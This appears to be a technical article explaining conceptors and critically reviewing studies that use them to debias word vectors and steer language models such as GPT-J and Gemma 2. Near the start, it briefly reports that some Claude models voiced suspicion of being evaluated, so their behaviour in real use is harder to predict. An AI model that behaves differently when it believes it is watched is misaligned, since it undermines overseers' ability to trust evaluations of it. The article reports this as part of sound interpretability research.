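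With an SAE, someone would have to work out which of a fixed list of latents relates to this situation. A written description is easier to use, but like an SAE label, it can read well and still be wrong. Anthropic presents the descriptions as what the model "internally represents", which is the company's interpretation. It collected the activations from an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one it released.

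Developers still need ways to look inside their models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and that it draws on interpretability research among other evidence. The article does not name the interpretability tools.

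The public evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is older. OpenAI published its persona study in 2025. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same year, after its interpretability team had made SAE research a lower priority. Neither shows whether the company behind it uses SAEs to check its current models before release.

The known work on conceptors comes from outside these companies. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier uses, including removing bias from word embeddings, learning sentence representations and steering the open models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The researchers, at two American universities, ran their own experiments on open-weight Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. None of the uses they list involves a developer studying its own commercial model, though companies may well try methods they never publish.

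## What is a conceptor, and how is it computed?

Conceptors come from research on recurrent neural networks, whose neurons feed back into one another so that activity can continue after the input stops. In *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, Jaeger (2014) wanted one network to store several patterns, reproduce any of them on demand and blend them. The network's activations stayed in a different region for each pattern, so a filter fitted to that region could select the pattern. Researchers later applied the same filter to word vectors and language models, where the activations come from examples of a concept instead of successive moments.

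### Storing several patterns in one network

Most of Jaeger's networks had about a hundred neurons with random connections. At each time step n, the network computes a new activation x from the previous one and an input signal p:

x(n+1) = tanh(W x(n) + W_in p(n+1) + b)

W holds the connections between neurons, W_in holds the connections from the input, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

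His main example has four patterns: two sine waves with periods of about 8.83 and 9.83 steps, and two similar random patterns that repeat every five steps.

1. Feed each pattern to the network in turn and record the activations.
2. Fit one conceptor C to each pattern's activations.
3. Recompute W so that the network can continue each sequence of activations without any input.
4. To recall a pattern, run the network with no input and multiply the activation by that pattern's conceptor at every step:

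x(n+1) = C tanh(W x(n) + b)

W now contains all four patterns, so without C to select one, the last step would give unpredictable results. The network reproduced each pattern closely when C was used, even though the two patterns in each pair were very similar.

To blend two patterns, Jaeger mixed their conceptors as (1 − μ)C₁ + μC₂. Values of μ between 0 and 1 give patterns between the originals, and values outside that range extrapolate beyond them. For two sine waves, varying μ from −2 to 3 produced periods from about 7.5 to 11.9 steps, far beyond the range of the two stored patterns.

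The repeated multiplication makes the filter much stronger here than it would be in a transformer. If the network otherwise passes a component on unchanged, three multiplications by 0.2 reduce it to 0.8% of its size. A conceptor at one layer of a transformer multiplies each token's activation only once.

### Deriving the formula

A conceptor is the matrix C that minimises

E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

E is the average over the recorded activations, and ‖C‖² is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The first term penalises C for changing the activations, and is zero when C is the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The second term penalises large entries and is zero when C is the zero matrix. The aperture α sets the balance between the two terms. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations under a penalty, but a conceptor can be computed without gradient descent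 because its objective has an exact solution.

The solution depends on the activations only through their average outer product, R = E[xxᵀ]. The entry of xxᵀ in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ, so R records how large each coordinate tends to be and which coordinates are large together. In terms of R, the objective is

tr(R) − 2 tr(CR) + tr(CRCᵀ) + α⁻² tr(CCᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to C is zero:

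−2R + 2CR + 2α⁻²C = 0

Moving R to the other side gives C(R + α⁻²I) = R, and therefore

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The objective is a bowl-shaped function of the entries of C, so it has no other minimum.

R is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches a vector. The stretching factor λ, or eigenvalue, is the average squared size of the activations along that direction. If Ru = λu, then

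Cu = λ/(λ + α⁻²) · u

C therefore has the same eigenvectors as R, and each eigenvalue λ of R becomes λ/(λ + α⁻²). The new eigenvalue is close to 1 in directions where the activations are strong, close to 0 where they are weak, and one half where λ equals α⁻².

Postmus and Abreu print the objective with a sum over the examples, but the solution they give uses an average. The difference matters because minimising the printed version with n examples would multiply the aperture by √n, which is a factor of ten for 100 examples.

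Fitting a conceptor requires inverting one matrix, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of entries in the activation. A conceptor also takes more storage than a difference vector. For activations with 4,096 entries, by Postmus and Abreu's count, a conceptor takes 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision, whereas a difference vector takes about 16 kilobytes.

### Aperture and quota

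Suppose R = diag(4, 0.25), the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.25. The activations are strong along the first axis and weak along the second. The table shows the conceptor's eigenvalues at three apertures and its effect on the activation (2, 1).

| Aperture α | α⁻² | Eigenvalues of C | Quota | (2, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 and 0.06 | 0.28 | (1.00, 0.06) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | (1.60, 0.20) |
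| 2 | 0.25 | 0.94 and 0.50 | 0.72 | (1.88, 0.50) |

The quota is the average of the conceptor's eigenvalues and measures how much of the space the conceptor lets through. For activations with 2,304 dimensions, a quota of 0.05 is equivalent to letting about 115 dimensions through in full, though the conceptor may instead let many more through in part. Quotas are comparable only at the same aperture. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use the quota to help choose which layer to steer.

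A hard projection keeps some directions unchanged and deletes the rest. Projecting (2, 1) onto the first axis gives (2, 0). The experimenter has to choose how many directions to keep, and this can mean keeping one direction and deleting another of nearly equal strength. A conceptor scales two such directions by nearly the same amount. As α grows, all the conceptor's non-zero eigenvalues approach 1, and it approaches a hard projection onto the space that the activations span. In the example, the activations span the whole plane, so the limit is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged.

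A conceptor weakens some directions of an activation relative to others, but it doesn't pull outlying activations back into the region that the examples occupy, as the common picture of an ellipsoid around the examples can suggest. At α = 1, the conceptor above turns (20, 1) into (16, 0.2), which is still far outside that region. A conceptor also doesn't record which side of the origin the examples were on, because xxᵀ is the same for x and −x. If polite prompts were all at (2, 0) and rude ones all at (−2, 0), their conceptors would be identical, whereas a difference vector keeps this information.

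The right aperture depends on the scale of the activations, because fitting with aperture α gives the same matrix as multiplying every activation by α and fitting with aperture 1. An aperture that suits one layer of a language model may therefore be far too large for another layer with larger activations. Jaeger took the name from photography, where the light reaching the film grows with the square of the lens opening, as the energy of the scaled activations grows with α².

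Jaeger used an aperture of α = 10 for the sine waves, but values between 630 and 1,000 looked best when he stored four chaotic signals in a network of 500 neurons. With a much smaller aperture the recalled signals lost their distinct shapes, and with a much larger one the network became overexcited. He suggests choosing the aperture that minimises attenuation, the share of the running network's signal energy that the conceptor removes. That aperture also gave the best recall in his tests, but he describes the rule as a heuristic.

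The aperture can also change after fitting, without the original activations. To multiply it by γ, replace each eigenvalue s of the conceptor with

s / (s + γ⁻²(1 − s))

Doubling the aperture turns 0.8 into 0.94, as in the table.

### What changes when the mean is subtracted

The formula for R does not subtract the average activation. R therefore has two parts:

R = Σ + μμᵀ

Here μ is the mean of the activations, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary around the mean. Centring the activations, which means subtracting μ from them first, leaves only Σ.

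In the earlier politeness example, half of the polite prompts were at (2, 0) and half at (2, 3), where the first number is politeness and the second is answer length. Their average is (2, 1.5). Without centring, R has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 4.5), and its strongest direction is close to the direction of the average. With centring, the rows are (0, 0) and (0, 2.25). Every entry involving politeness is now zero because all the polite prompts have the same amount of it.

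At α = 1, the centred conceptor is diag(0, 0.69). Multiplying an activation by it directly would erase politeness, which is the opposite of what someone fitting it to polite prompts would expect. A centred conceptor makes more sense as a filter for deviations from the mean m, which the edit then adds back:

h → m + C(h − m)

For a rude prompt at (0, 0.5), this gives (2, 0.81). All of the change in politeness comes from m, and C determines how much of the prompt's difference from m in length is kept. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) replaces C with I − C and adds a gain β, which gives the edit m + β(I − C)(h − m).

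Without centring, the nearly constant components of a language model's activations, which an SAE's biases learn to cancel, produce large eigenvalues in R whatever the examples are about. Conceptors for unrelated concepts can therefore look similar.

A third choice is to fit one conceptor to positive and negative examples together, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues do. With equal numbers of each, the uncentred matrix works out to

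R = ½(Σ₊ + Σ₋) + mmᵀ + ¼vvᵀ

where m is now the average of all the examples and v is the difference vector. Subtracting m removes the background term mmᵀ and keeps the term for the difference vector. Centring each set on its own average would remove both. The pooled matrix includes the line along which the two sets differ, but because vvᵀ has no sign, it can't show which end is positive.

### NOT, AND and OR

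Conceptors can be combined without going back to the examples, because R can be recovered from C and the aperture. At aperture 1, R = C(I − C)⁻¹. Jaeger defined three operations this way and named them after Boolean operations.

NOT C is I − C. It lets through what C holds back, so A = diag(0.8, 0.2) becomes diag(0.2, 0.8). The result is also the conceptor for data with the inverse matrix R⁻¹, which are weak where the original data were strong. At other apertures, both R and the aperture have to be inverted, because the eigenvalues of I − C are

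α⁻²/(λ + α⁻²) = λ⁻¹/(λ⁻¹ + α²)

and the right-hand side is the conceptor formula for R⁻¹ at aperture 1/α. Postmus and Abreu give I − C correctly, but they equate it with a formula that inverts R and leaves the aperture alone. The two agree only at α = 1. For λ = 4 and α = 2, I − C gives 0.06 and the other formula gives 0.5.

OR adds the matrices from which the two conceptors come. Let B = diag(0.5, 0.5), which comes from Q = diag(1, 1). Then R + Q = diag(5, 1.25), and

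A OR B = diag(0.83, 0.56)

OR differs slightly from fitting one conceptor to the pooled examples. Pooling equal numbers of examples averages R and Q, which gives diag(0.71, 0.38) at the same aperture. Jaeger deliberately left out the division by two, so OR adds R and Q and always lets through at least as much as either conceptor alone.

AND follows from De Morgan's law, by which "a and b" means the same as "not (not a or not b)". NOT inverts the matrices and OR adds them, so AND has the underlying matrix (R⁻¹ + Q⁻¹)⁻¹. Written in terms of the conceptors, it is

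A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

On the first axis, 1/0.8 + 1/0.5 − 1 = 2.25, whose inverse is 0.44. On the second, 1/0.2 + 1/0.5 − 1 = 6, whose inverse is 0.17. The result, diag(0.44, 0.17), lets through less than either A or B on both axes.

Postmus and Abreu misprint De Morgan's law as "not (a or b)", without the two inner negations. In this example, the misprinted version would give diag(0.17, 0.44), which swaps the strong and weak axes. Their formula for AND is correct, so the misprint may not have affected their experiments.

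The formula for AND requires the inverse of C, which doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because C then has some zero eigenvalues. Jaeger uses a limit in this case, which keeps only directions in the span of both sets of examples. Two sets of 100 activations in a space of 2,304 dimensions will generally have no direction in common, so the exact result is a matrix of zeros. In practice, the computed result depends on how the software treats eigenvalues close to zero.

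Jaeger tested the operations on two tasks. In the first, a network of ten neurons was used to recognise which of nine men had spoken a Japanese vowel sound. For each speaker, he fitted a conceptor to the network's activations, then built a second one meaning "none of the other eight" by combining the other speakers' conceptors with OR and applying NOT to the result. He scored how well a recording x fitted a conceptor C by computing xᵀCx, with larger values meaning a better fit. Adding the scores from the two conceptors gave an average of 3.4 errors on 370 recordings, compared with 8.4 using only the speaker's own conceptor and 5.9 using only the negated one. Other methods of the time made between 4 and 10 errors.

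In the second task, a network of 100 neurons learned periodic patterns one after another. OR gave the space already in use, and NOT gave the space still free, so the network could store each new pattern there without damaging the old ones. Exact repeats of three earlier patterns took no extra space. Recall failed only for the last pattern, when the quota had reached 0.99.

### Where the logic departs from Boolean algebra

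Many laws of Boolean logic hold for conceptors. The order and grouping of a series of ORs or ANDs make no difference, two NOTs cancel, and De Morgan's law works in both directions. But the operations count repeated evidence twice, so combining a conceptor with itself changes it, unlike in Boolean logic, where "a or a" is just a. If A = diag(0.8, 0.2), then A OR A doubles R and gives diag(0.89, 0.33), while A AND A gives diag(0.67, 0.11). This is equivalent to multiplying A's aperture by √2 for OR and dividing it by √2 for AND.

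Other laws fail for the same reason. "A or not A" should cover everything, but it gives diag(0.81, 0.81). Under the absorption law, "a and (a or b)" should reduce to a, but it gives 0.69 on the first axis, where A has 0.8. These errors shrink as the eigenvalues approach 0 or 1, which may be why repeated patterns used no extra space in the memory test.

The distributive law, by which "a and (b or c)" equals "(a and b) or (a and c)", fails even for hard projections. Suppose a, b and c are the projections onto the three lines from the earlier superposition example, which lie in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart. The second and third lines together span the plane, so "b or c" is the projection onto the whole plane, and "a and (b or c)" is a. But the first line meets each of the others only at the origin, so "a and b" and "a and c" are both zero, and so is "(a and b) or (a and c)". Overlapping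 features therefore don't behave like overlapping sets of objects, and rewriting an expression in a way that ordinary logic allows can delete a feature completely.

### Removing common variance from word vectors

The first applications of conceptors to language used the NOT operation to filter word vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, had found that these vectors work better if you subtract their mean and remove a few of the directions in which they vary most. Those directions mostly reflect how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning.

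In *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation*, Liu, Ungar and Sedoc (2018) fitted a conceptor C to the vectors of common words and multiplied every word vector by I − C. This shrinks the strongest directions most, instead of deleting them. The table shows the rank correlation (× 100) between vector similarity and people's ratings of word similarity.

| Vectors and test | Unfiltered | Top directions deleted | Conceptor NOT |
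|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, SimLex | 44.2 | 45.1 | 46.8 |
| Word2Vec, SimVerb | 36.4 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Word2Vec, MTurk | 68.2 | 69.4 | 66.8 |
| GloVe, SimLex | 40.8 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| GloVe, SimVerb | 28.3 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| GloVe, MTurk | 69.3 | 70.9 | 71.1 |

Across the seven tests and both sets of vectors, the conceptor did better than deletion in 12 of 14 comparisons, though often only slightly. Filtering made results worse on some tasks. On one set of sentence pairs from the European Parliament, filtering the Word2Vec vectors lowered the correlation with human ratings from 53 to 35.

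The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of softness, because the two methods treat the mean differently. The older method subtracts it before deleting anything, while Liu and colleagues leave it in and rely on the conceptor to shrink it.

The benefit was smaller in systems that learn from the vectors. In a task that tracks what a user wants in a dialogue, with only 600 training dialogues, the conceptor method raised average accuracy with GloVe from 90.3% to 92.4%, while deletion raised it to 90.8%. Liu and colleagues found the two methods equivalent in text classification, and suggest that a network with enough training data can learn to compensate for small differences between the vectors. Neither method visibly improved Fasttext vectors, which also use information about parts of words.

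### Removing social bias

Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, applied the same operation to a chosen property, gender. They fitted conceptors to the vectors of gendered words and used NOT to shrink the directions in which those words vary. They used three word lists: pronouns and similar words, a longer set of gendered terms, and first names. They fitted a conceptor to each list separately and to all the words pooled, and also combined the three lists' conceptors with OR.

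The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether one group of words is closer to male terms than another group is. A score of zero means no difference. These are the scores for career words compared with family words, where a positive score links careers to men:

| Representation | Original | Gender direction deleted | NOT, pronouns | NOT, three lists with OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.78 | 1.24 | 0.13 | −0.51 |
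| Word2Vec | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| Fasttext | 1.67 | 1.45 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| ELMo | 1.79 | – | 0.70 | −0.85 |
| BERT | 1.21 | – | 1.31 | 0.97 |

On the first three, which give each word one fixed vector, the conceptor reduced the association much more than deleting a single direction did. Results were mixed on ELMo and BERT, which are language models whose vectors depend on the surrounding text. On BERT, filtering with pronouns slightly increased the association. In a test comparing science and arts words, the OR filter changed BERT's score from −0.91 to 0.97, which reversed the bias without reducing it.

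The significance test that Karve and colleagues used checks only for bias in the original direction, so it doesn't detect such reversals when the bias starts out positive. ELMo's score of −0.85 passes easily, although the association is almost half as strong as the original one. Deletion can also reverse the bias. In a comparison of mathematics and arts words, it changed Word2Vec's score from 1.00 to −1.09, while the OR filter changed it to −0.47.

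*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) extended the approach to larger models. In one comparison, a conceptor fitted to pronouns lowered the average size of the bias over six tests from 0.620 to 0.486. Most of the improvement came from one test, whose score fell from 0.949 to 0.102. Another test barely changed, and in a third the bias grew from −0.094 to −0.472.

Even a filter that brings a bias score to zero may leave the bias available to the rest of the model. At any finite aperture, I − C shrinks directions without deleting them, so a linear probe can undo its effect, as Razdan and Balamurugan point out. If the filter reduces a direction to 6% of its size, the probe can multiply its weight for that direction by about 17. They trained new probes to detect seven traits, such as sycophancy, in the activations of three language models. Average accuracy was 89.3% both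 with and without the filter. LEACE, a method designed to erase what a linear probe can read, reduced accuracy to 66.3% by deleting a single direction. The conceptor filter in this test hardly changed the activations, so the result is only weak evidence about stronger filters, although a linear probe can in principle undo those too if their aperture is finite.

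## How well do conceptors steer language models?

A conceptor can remove a bias from word vectors just by shrinking components they already contain. Steering often requires more, because the activation may lack the property the user wants. Two studies nevertheless report that multiplying activations by a conceptor steers language models better than adding a vector. The first provides fairly good evidence for this on single-word tasks. The second compared conceptors with vectors that had little chance of doing well on its test. A third study found that, in one version of the edit, most of the effect may come from something other than the conceptor.

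### Word tasks on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

Postmus and Abreu ran the first test on two open models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. They used simple word tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. Postmus's bachelor's thesis, which Abreu and Jaeger supervised, describes the procedure on GPT-J:

1. Write 100 prompts that each demonstrate the task with word pairs and stop before the last answer, as in "old:young, vanish:appear, dark:".
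2. Record the activation at the final colon, at one layer.
3. Average the 100 activations to get a vector h̄, or fit a conceptor C to them.
4. Give the model a new word with no demonstrations, such as "simple:", and edit its activation at the same layer.
5. Check whether the first token of the model's answer is correct.

The two edits are

h → h + βh̄ (addition)

h → βCh (conceptor)

Here h̄ is a plain average, not a difference vector. The mean-centred versions first subtract μ, the average activation over a sample of general text:

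h → h + β(h̄ − μ)

h → μ + βC(h − μ)

Mean-centred addition uses a difference vector with general text as the negative examples, so it is a more relevant baseline for the conceptor than plain addition. On the antonym task with GPT-J, plain addition scored 20.5%, mean-centred addition 31.2% and the conceptor 52.1%.

The thesis reports somewhat lower scores for antonyms but the same ranking. The table shows the thesis's results for the mean-centred versions at layer 14, averaged over five runs with 1,000 test words each.

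| Task | Example | Addition | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | good → bad | 24.3% | 46.1% |
| Capitalisation | word → Word | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Countries to capitals | Netherlands → Amsterdam | 57.4% | 79.4% |
| English to French | hello → bonjour | 5.6% | 48.0% |
| Present to past | go → went | 82.9% | 91.2% |
| Singular to plural | mouse → mice | 87.1% | 95.1% |

The conceptor did better on all six tasks, though the gap for capitalisation was negligible. Its advantage began at layer 11. It was slightly behind in the earliest layers tested, where every method did badly.

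Postmus tuned the gains and apertures only on antonyms, so the other five tasks test whether those settings carry over. The conceptor's settings evidently carried over, but addition's score of 5.6% on French is so low that a different gain might have improved it a lot.

The thesis reports a significant difference for each task, but those tests only cover variation between random runs. A test across the six tasks and all the layers gives p = 0.04, which is weaker evidence that the advantage would extend to new tasks. (The thesis also prints a t value of 64 for the overall difference at layer 14, but the means and standard deviations beside it give about 2.1.)

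Postmus and Abreu also combined pairs of tasks. They report that joining two conceptors with AND steered better than adding the two vectors. They show these results in a chart but don't give exact scores.

### How a filter can supply what is missing

A filter can make a model give antonyms even when the new prompt contains no sign of the task. The formula suggests an explanation, but neither the paper nor the thesis tests it.

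Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. The first is a background value that is about the same in all text, and the second represents the task. The demonstration prompts all have the activation (10, 2), and a bare test word has (10, 0).

| Edit | Test word moves to |
|---|---|
| Add the average, β = 1 | (20, 2) |
| Add the mean-centred average, β = 1 | (10, 2) |
| Multiply by the conceptor, α = 1 and β = 1 | (9.5, 1.9) |

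The conceptor raises the task component from 0 to 1.9 because the two components always occurred together in the examples. C records that correlation, so a strong background produces some of the task component. Plain addition also supplies the task component, but it doubles the background, which may be why it does worse than the other two methods in practice.

In this example, mean-centred addition does as well as the conceptor, so the example doesn't explain the gap between them on GPT-J. One possible reason is that addition leaves the rest of the activation in place, including whatever would have led the model to continue the bare word differently, whereas the conceptor shrinks everything that was weak in the demonstrations.

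The mean-centred conceptor would do nothing in this example, because subtracting the background (10, 0) takes the test word to (0, 0), and a filter returns zero when its input is zero. It works well on GPT-J, presumably because real test prompts and the demonstrations share other features that general text lacks, such as ending in a colon. The filter can then use the correlation between those features and the task.

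Removing the rest of an activation should do little harm when only the first token of the answer counts, but it could do much more harm in a long answer, which depends on many details of the preceding text. Razdan and Balamurugan tested conceptors in both settings on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

On the six word tasks, the uncentred conceptor matched or beat addition in 14 of 18 comparisons. The comparison favoured the conceptor because it was tuned over 24 combinations of aperture and gain at each layer, while addition used a single fixed gain. The scoring also ignored letter case, so it couldn't test capitalisation properly.

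They then applied the uncentred edit βCh to free-form answers, with conceptors fitted to traits such as sycophancy and humour. A language model rated the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100, and the score was 0 for all seven traits in all three models, at both gains they tried. Other apertures might work better, but success on one-word answers doesn't guarantee usable text.

### Filtering and adding in one edit

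Mean-centring turns a conceptor edit into an affine map, which is a multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector:

h → Ah + b

The mean-centred conceptor is an affine map with matrix A = βC and offset b = μ − βCμ. For a difference vector v, A is the identity matrix and b = βv. An affine map can therefore filter an activation through A and shift it in a chosen direction through b at the same time.

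The push's effect depends on the centre. Postmus and Abreu centre on general text, which contains no information about the task, so any task-specific effect has to come from C. If the centre is instead the mean of the target examples, the push itself moves activations towards the target. In the earlier example of the rude prompt, all of the gain in politeness came from that mean.

Abreu, Postmus and colleagues developed affine conceptors further in a 2025 manuscript, *From Steering Vectors to Conceptors*. According to Razdan and Balamurugan, it provides maps that can be combined and that include both centring and amplification along particular directions.

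*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* uses affine subspaces instead of conceptors. It represents a concept with many possible values as a flat region that need not pass through the origin, and steers by sampling points from that region. Repeated samples can produce different outputs related to the same concept, whereas a fixed vector always shifts the activations in the same way.

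### One conceptor for both poles

In May 2026, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested conceptors on free-form text with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They chose three concepts, each with two opposite poles: sentiment (positive or negative), political leaning (left or right) and depression (depressive or healthy language). For each concept, they fitted a single conceptor to both sides of 100 pairs of contrasting sentences.

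They tried two edits:

h → βCh (replacement)

h → (1 − β)h + βCh (interpolation)

Their main measure is the win ratio, the share of prompts on which automatic classifiers score the steered answer higher than the unsteered one for the target concept. They compared the conceptor with two vectors. "Addition" is the average activation over all the training sentences, and "DiffMean" is that average minus the average over random neutral sentences. The table shows the results on 500 held-out prompts.

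| Model and concept | Conceptor | Addition | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B, political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, depression | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B, political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B, depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win ratio is about 0.02. The gaps between the conceptor and the better of the two vectors are too large to be due to chance for sentiment on both models and for political leaning on the 9B model. The other gaps are between 0.02 and 0.04, which could easily be noise.

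The held-out results are a much better guide than the more impressive results of an earlier comparison on 50 prompts, where conceptors scored 0.70 to 0.82 across most layers of the 2B model and the vectors scored 0.50 to 0.62. For that comparison, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues picked the best setting for each layer and method, from up to 63 settings for conceptors and only four for each vector. If every setting were an independent coin toss on each prompt, the best of 63 would average about 0.67 and the best of four about 0.57. Picking the best setting probably inflated the actual scores by less than this, because neighbouring settings give similar results.

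### Which vector did the conceptor beat?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compute DiffMean by averaging the positive and negative sentiment poles together, because they wanted to steer towards the concept in general instead of one of its poles. This largely cancels the difference between the poles, whereas the usual DiffMean vector points from negative to positive sentiment.

To see what each edit can do, suppose the first number measures sentiment and the second measures how emotional the text is. Positive sentences are at (2, 1), negative ones at (−2, 1) and neutral ones at (0, 0). The ordinary difference vector is (4, 0), while the study's version is (0, 1), which has no sentiment component. At α = 1, the two-pole conceptor is diag(0.8, 0.5).

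| Activation | Ordinary difference vector, β = 0.5 | The study's DiffMean, β = 1 | Two-pole conceptor, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly positive (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.6, 1) |
| Balanced (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Mildly negative (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 1) |

The conceptor strengthens whichever sentiment an activation already has, positive or negative, and no positive gain reverses it. The difference vector moves all three activations towards positive sentiment, as most people would expect from an edit that steers towards it.

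This undermines one of the study's central arguments. On the Gemma models, the ten strongest directions of the pooled sentiment data contain at least 95% of the ordinary difference vector's squared length. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that a conceptor can therefore achieve any effect that addition can. The conclusion doesn't follow. A filter that lets a direction through keeps whatever amount of it the activation already has, and the sign of that amount, whereas addition supplies a chosen amount with a chosen sign. (When the features are correlated, a filter can turn some of one into another, as with the antonyms, but the user still can't choose the pole.)

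The win ratio suits the conceptor because it rewards amplification. On a negative prompt, a win means a more negative answer. An appendix gives results by pole for sentiment on Gemma 2 2B, including the ordinary difference vector with either sign:

| Edit | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pole conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Difference vector, towards positive | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
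| Difference vector, towards negative | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the conceptor as balanced, but on negative prompts it won slightly less than half the time. The difference vectors did badly only when they pointed in the opposite direction to the prompt. Using the positive vector on positive prompts and the negative vector on negative ones would average 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the conceptor. Unlike using the conceptor, this would require knowing whether each prompt is positive or negative. A simple rule could choose the vector based on which side of the midpoint the activation lies, but the researchers didn't try one.

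A multiple-choice test of political leaning on Gemma 2 2B fits the same account. Each of 300 questions had a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and two neutral ones. The conceptor raised the share of left-leaning choices from 70% to 84% and reduced neutral choices from 8% to zero. When given the instruction "You are a republican", the unsteered model chose left 50% of the time and right 44%, and the conceptor raised these to 54% and 46%. The conceptor removed the neutral answers in both cases, but it did not let the user choose whether the model leaned left or right.

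The published examples also include a likely side effect. When asked what it loves most about its family, the unsteered model answered that it is a language model and has no family. With the sentiment conceptor, it described family camping trips and holiday baking as its own experiences. The win ratio doesn't penalise this kind of change.

### Degenerate outputs

Steering can also make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues called a setting degenerate if its answers were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones. This happened in 58% of settings for addition, 38% for replacement with a conceptor, 30% for DiffMean and 13% for interpolation.

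The paper's introduction compares the gentler conceptor edit, interpolation (13%), with the worse of the two vectors (58%). Replacement, which the paper recommends for the strongest steering, produced degenerate output more often than DiffMean. Interpolation was also less effective than replacement in typical settings, with a median win ratio of 0.40 for sentiment and 0.38 for political leaning, compared with 0.52 and 0.50. The typical interpolation setting therefore did worse than no steering, and the typical replacement setting did about as well as no steering.

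The percentages also depend on which gains the researchers tried. They tested interpolation only at gains from 0.4 to 0.8. At those gains, interpolation multiplies each of the conceptor's directions by

1 − β(1 − s)

where s is the conceptor's eigenvalue. This always lies between 0.2 and 1, so the edit can't enlarge any part of the activation. The vectors had gains of up to 5, and replacement had gains of up to 10. A fairer comparison would match the methods on steering success and then compare how often the text breaks down.

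### Does quota find the right layer?

Conceptors may still help researchers choose which layer to steer. They usually do this by training a probe at each layer, which requires labelled data. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead computed the quota (the average of the conceptor's eigenvalues) at each layer, using their 100 sentence pairs and an aperture of 10. They checked how well the quota tracked the accuracy of probes trained on six public datasets, adding Qwen 2.5 3B as a third model.

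For most combinations of model and dataset, the correlation across layers was between 0.7 and 0.96. A simpler measure, the share of the activations' energy in their ten strongest directions, did worse than quota on Gemma 2 9B and on five of the six datasets for Qwen. On Gemma 2 2B, it did better than quota on four of the six datasets.

The highest correlation, 0.96, is less useful than it sounds because it comes from a dataset of Reddit posts about depression on which probes scored roughly 0.96 to 0.99 at every layer. There was little to gain from choosing one layer over another. Probe accuracy is also only an indirect guide to steering. In AxBench, the linear probe's direction was among the best at detecting concepts but the worst at producing them.

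Another problem with treating the quota as the size of a concept is that the number of sentences limits it. Each conceptor comes from 200 sentences, so at most 200 of its eigenvalues can be above zero, and their sum can't exceed 200. On Gemma 2 2B, the average sum was 196.4 for sentiment, 197.3 for political leaning and 197.8 for depression, so nearly all 200 eigenvalues must be close to 1. At this aperture, the conceptor is almost a hard projection, which keeps the space spanned by the 200 sentences and deletes the rest.

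The three sums mostly reflect the number of sentences, and half as many sentences would have capped them at 100. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret the order of the sums as a sign that depression is more complex than sentiment, but the small remaining differences could come from how varied the sentences are or how large their activations are. The steering experiments used apertures from 0.001 to 10, so the steering filters may have been softer than the ones these sums describe.

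### Combining concepts with AND and NOT

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also tested whether conceptors for two concepts can be combined. They wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. In each question, one answer fitted both concepts, one fitted only the first, one fitted only the second and one was neutral. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B assigned to each answer, using the best setting for every method.

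They expected the result to depend on how much the two concepts overlap. Their measure compares the ten strongest directions for each concept and ranges from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 1 for identical ones. Political leaning and sentiment scored about 0.19, and abortion and LGBTQ rights about 0.50. (The conceptors are uncentred, so one strong background direction shared by all text would be enough to add 0.1.)

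Combining the political leaning and sentiment conceptors with AND raised the probability of the answer that fitted both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often. Combining the sentiment conceptor with NOT political leaning raised the probability of the sentiment-only answer from 0.27 to 0.33. Most of that increase came from the neutral answer, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while the political answer barely changed.

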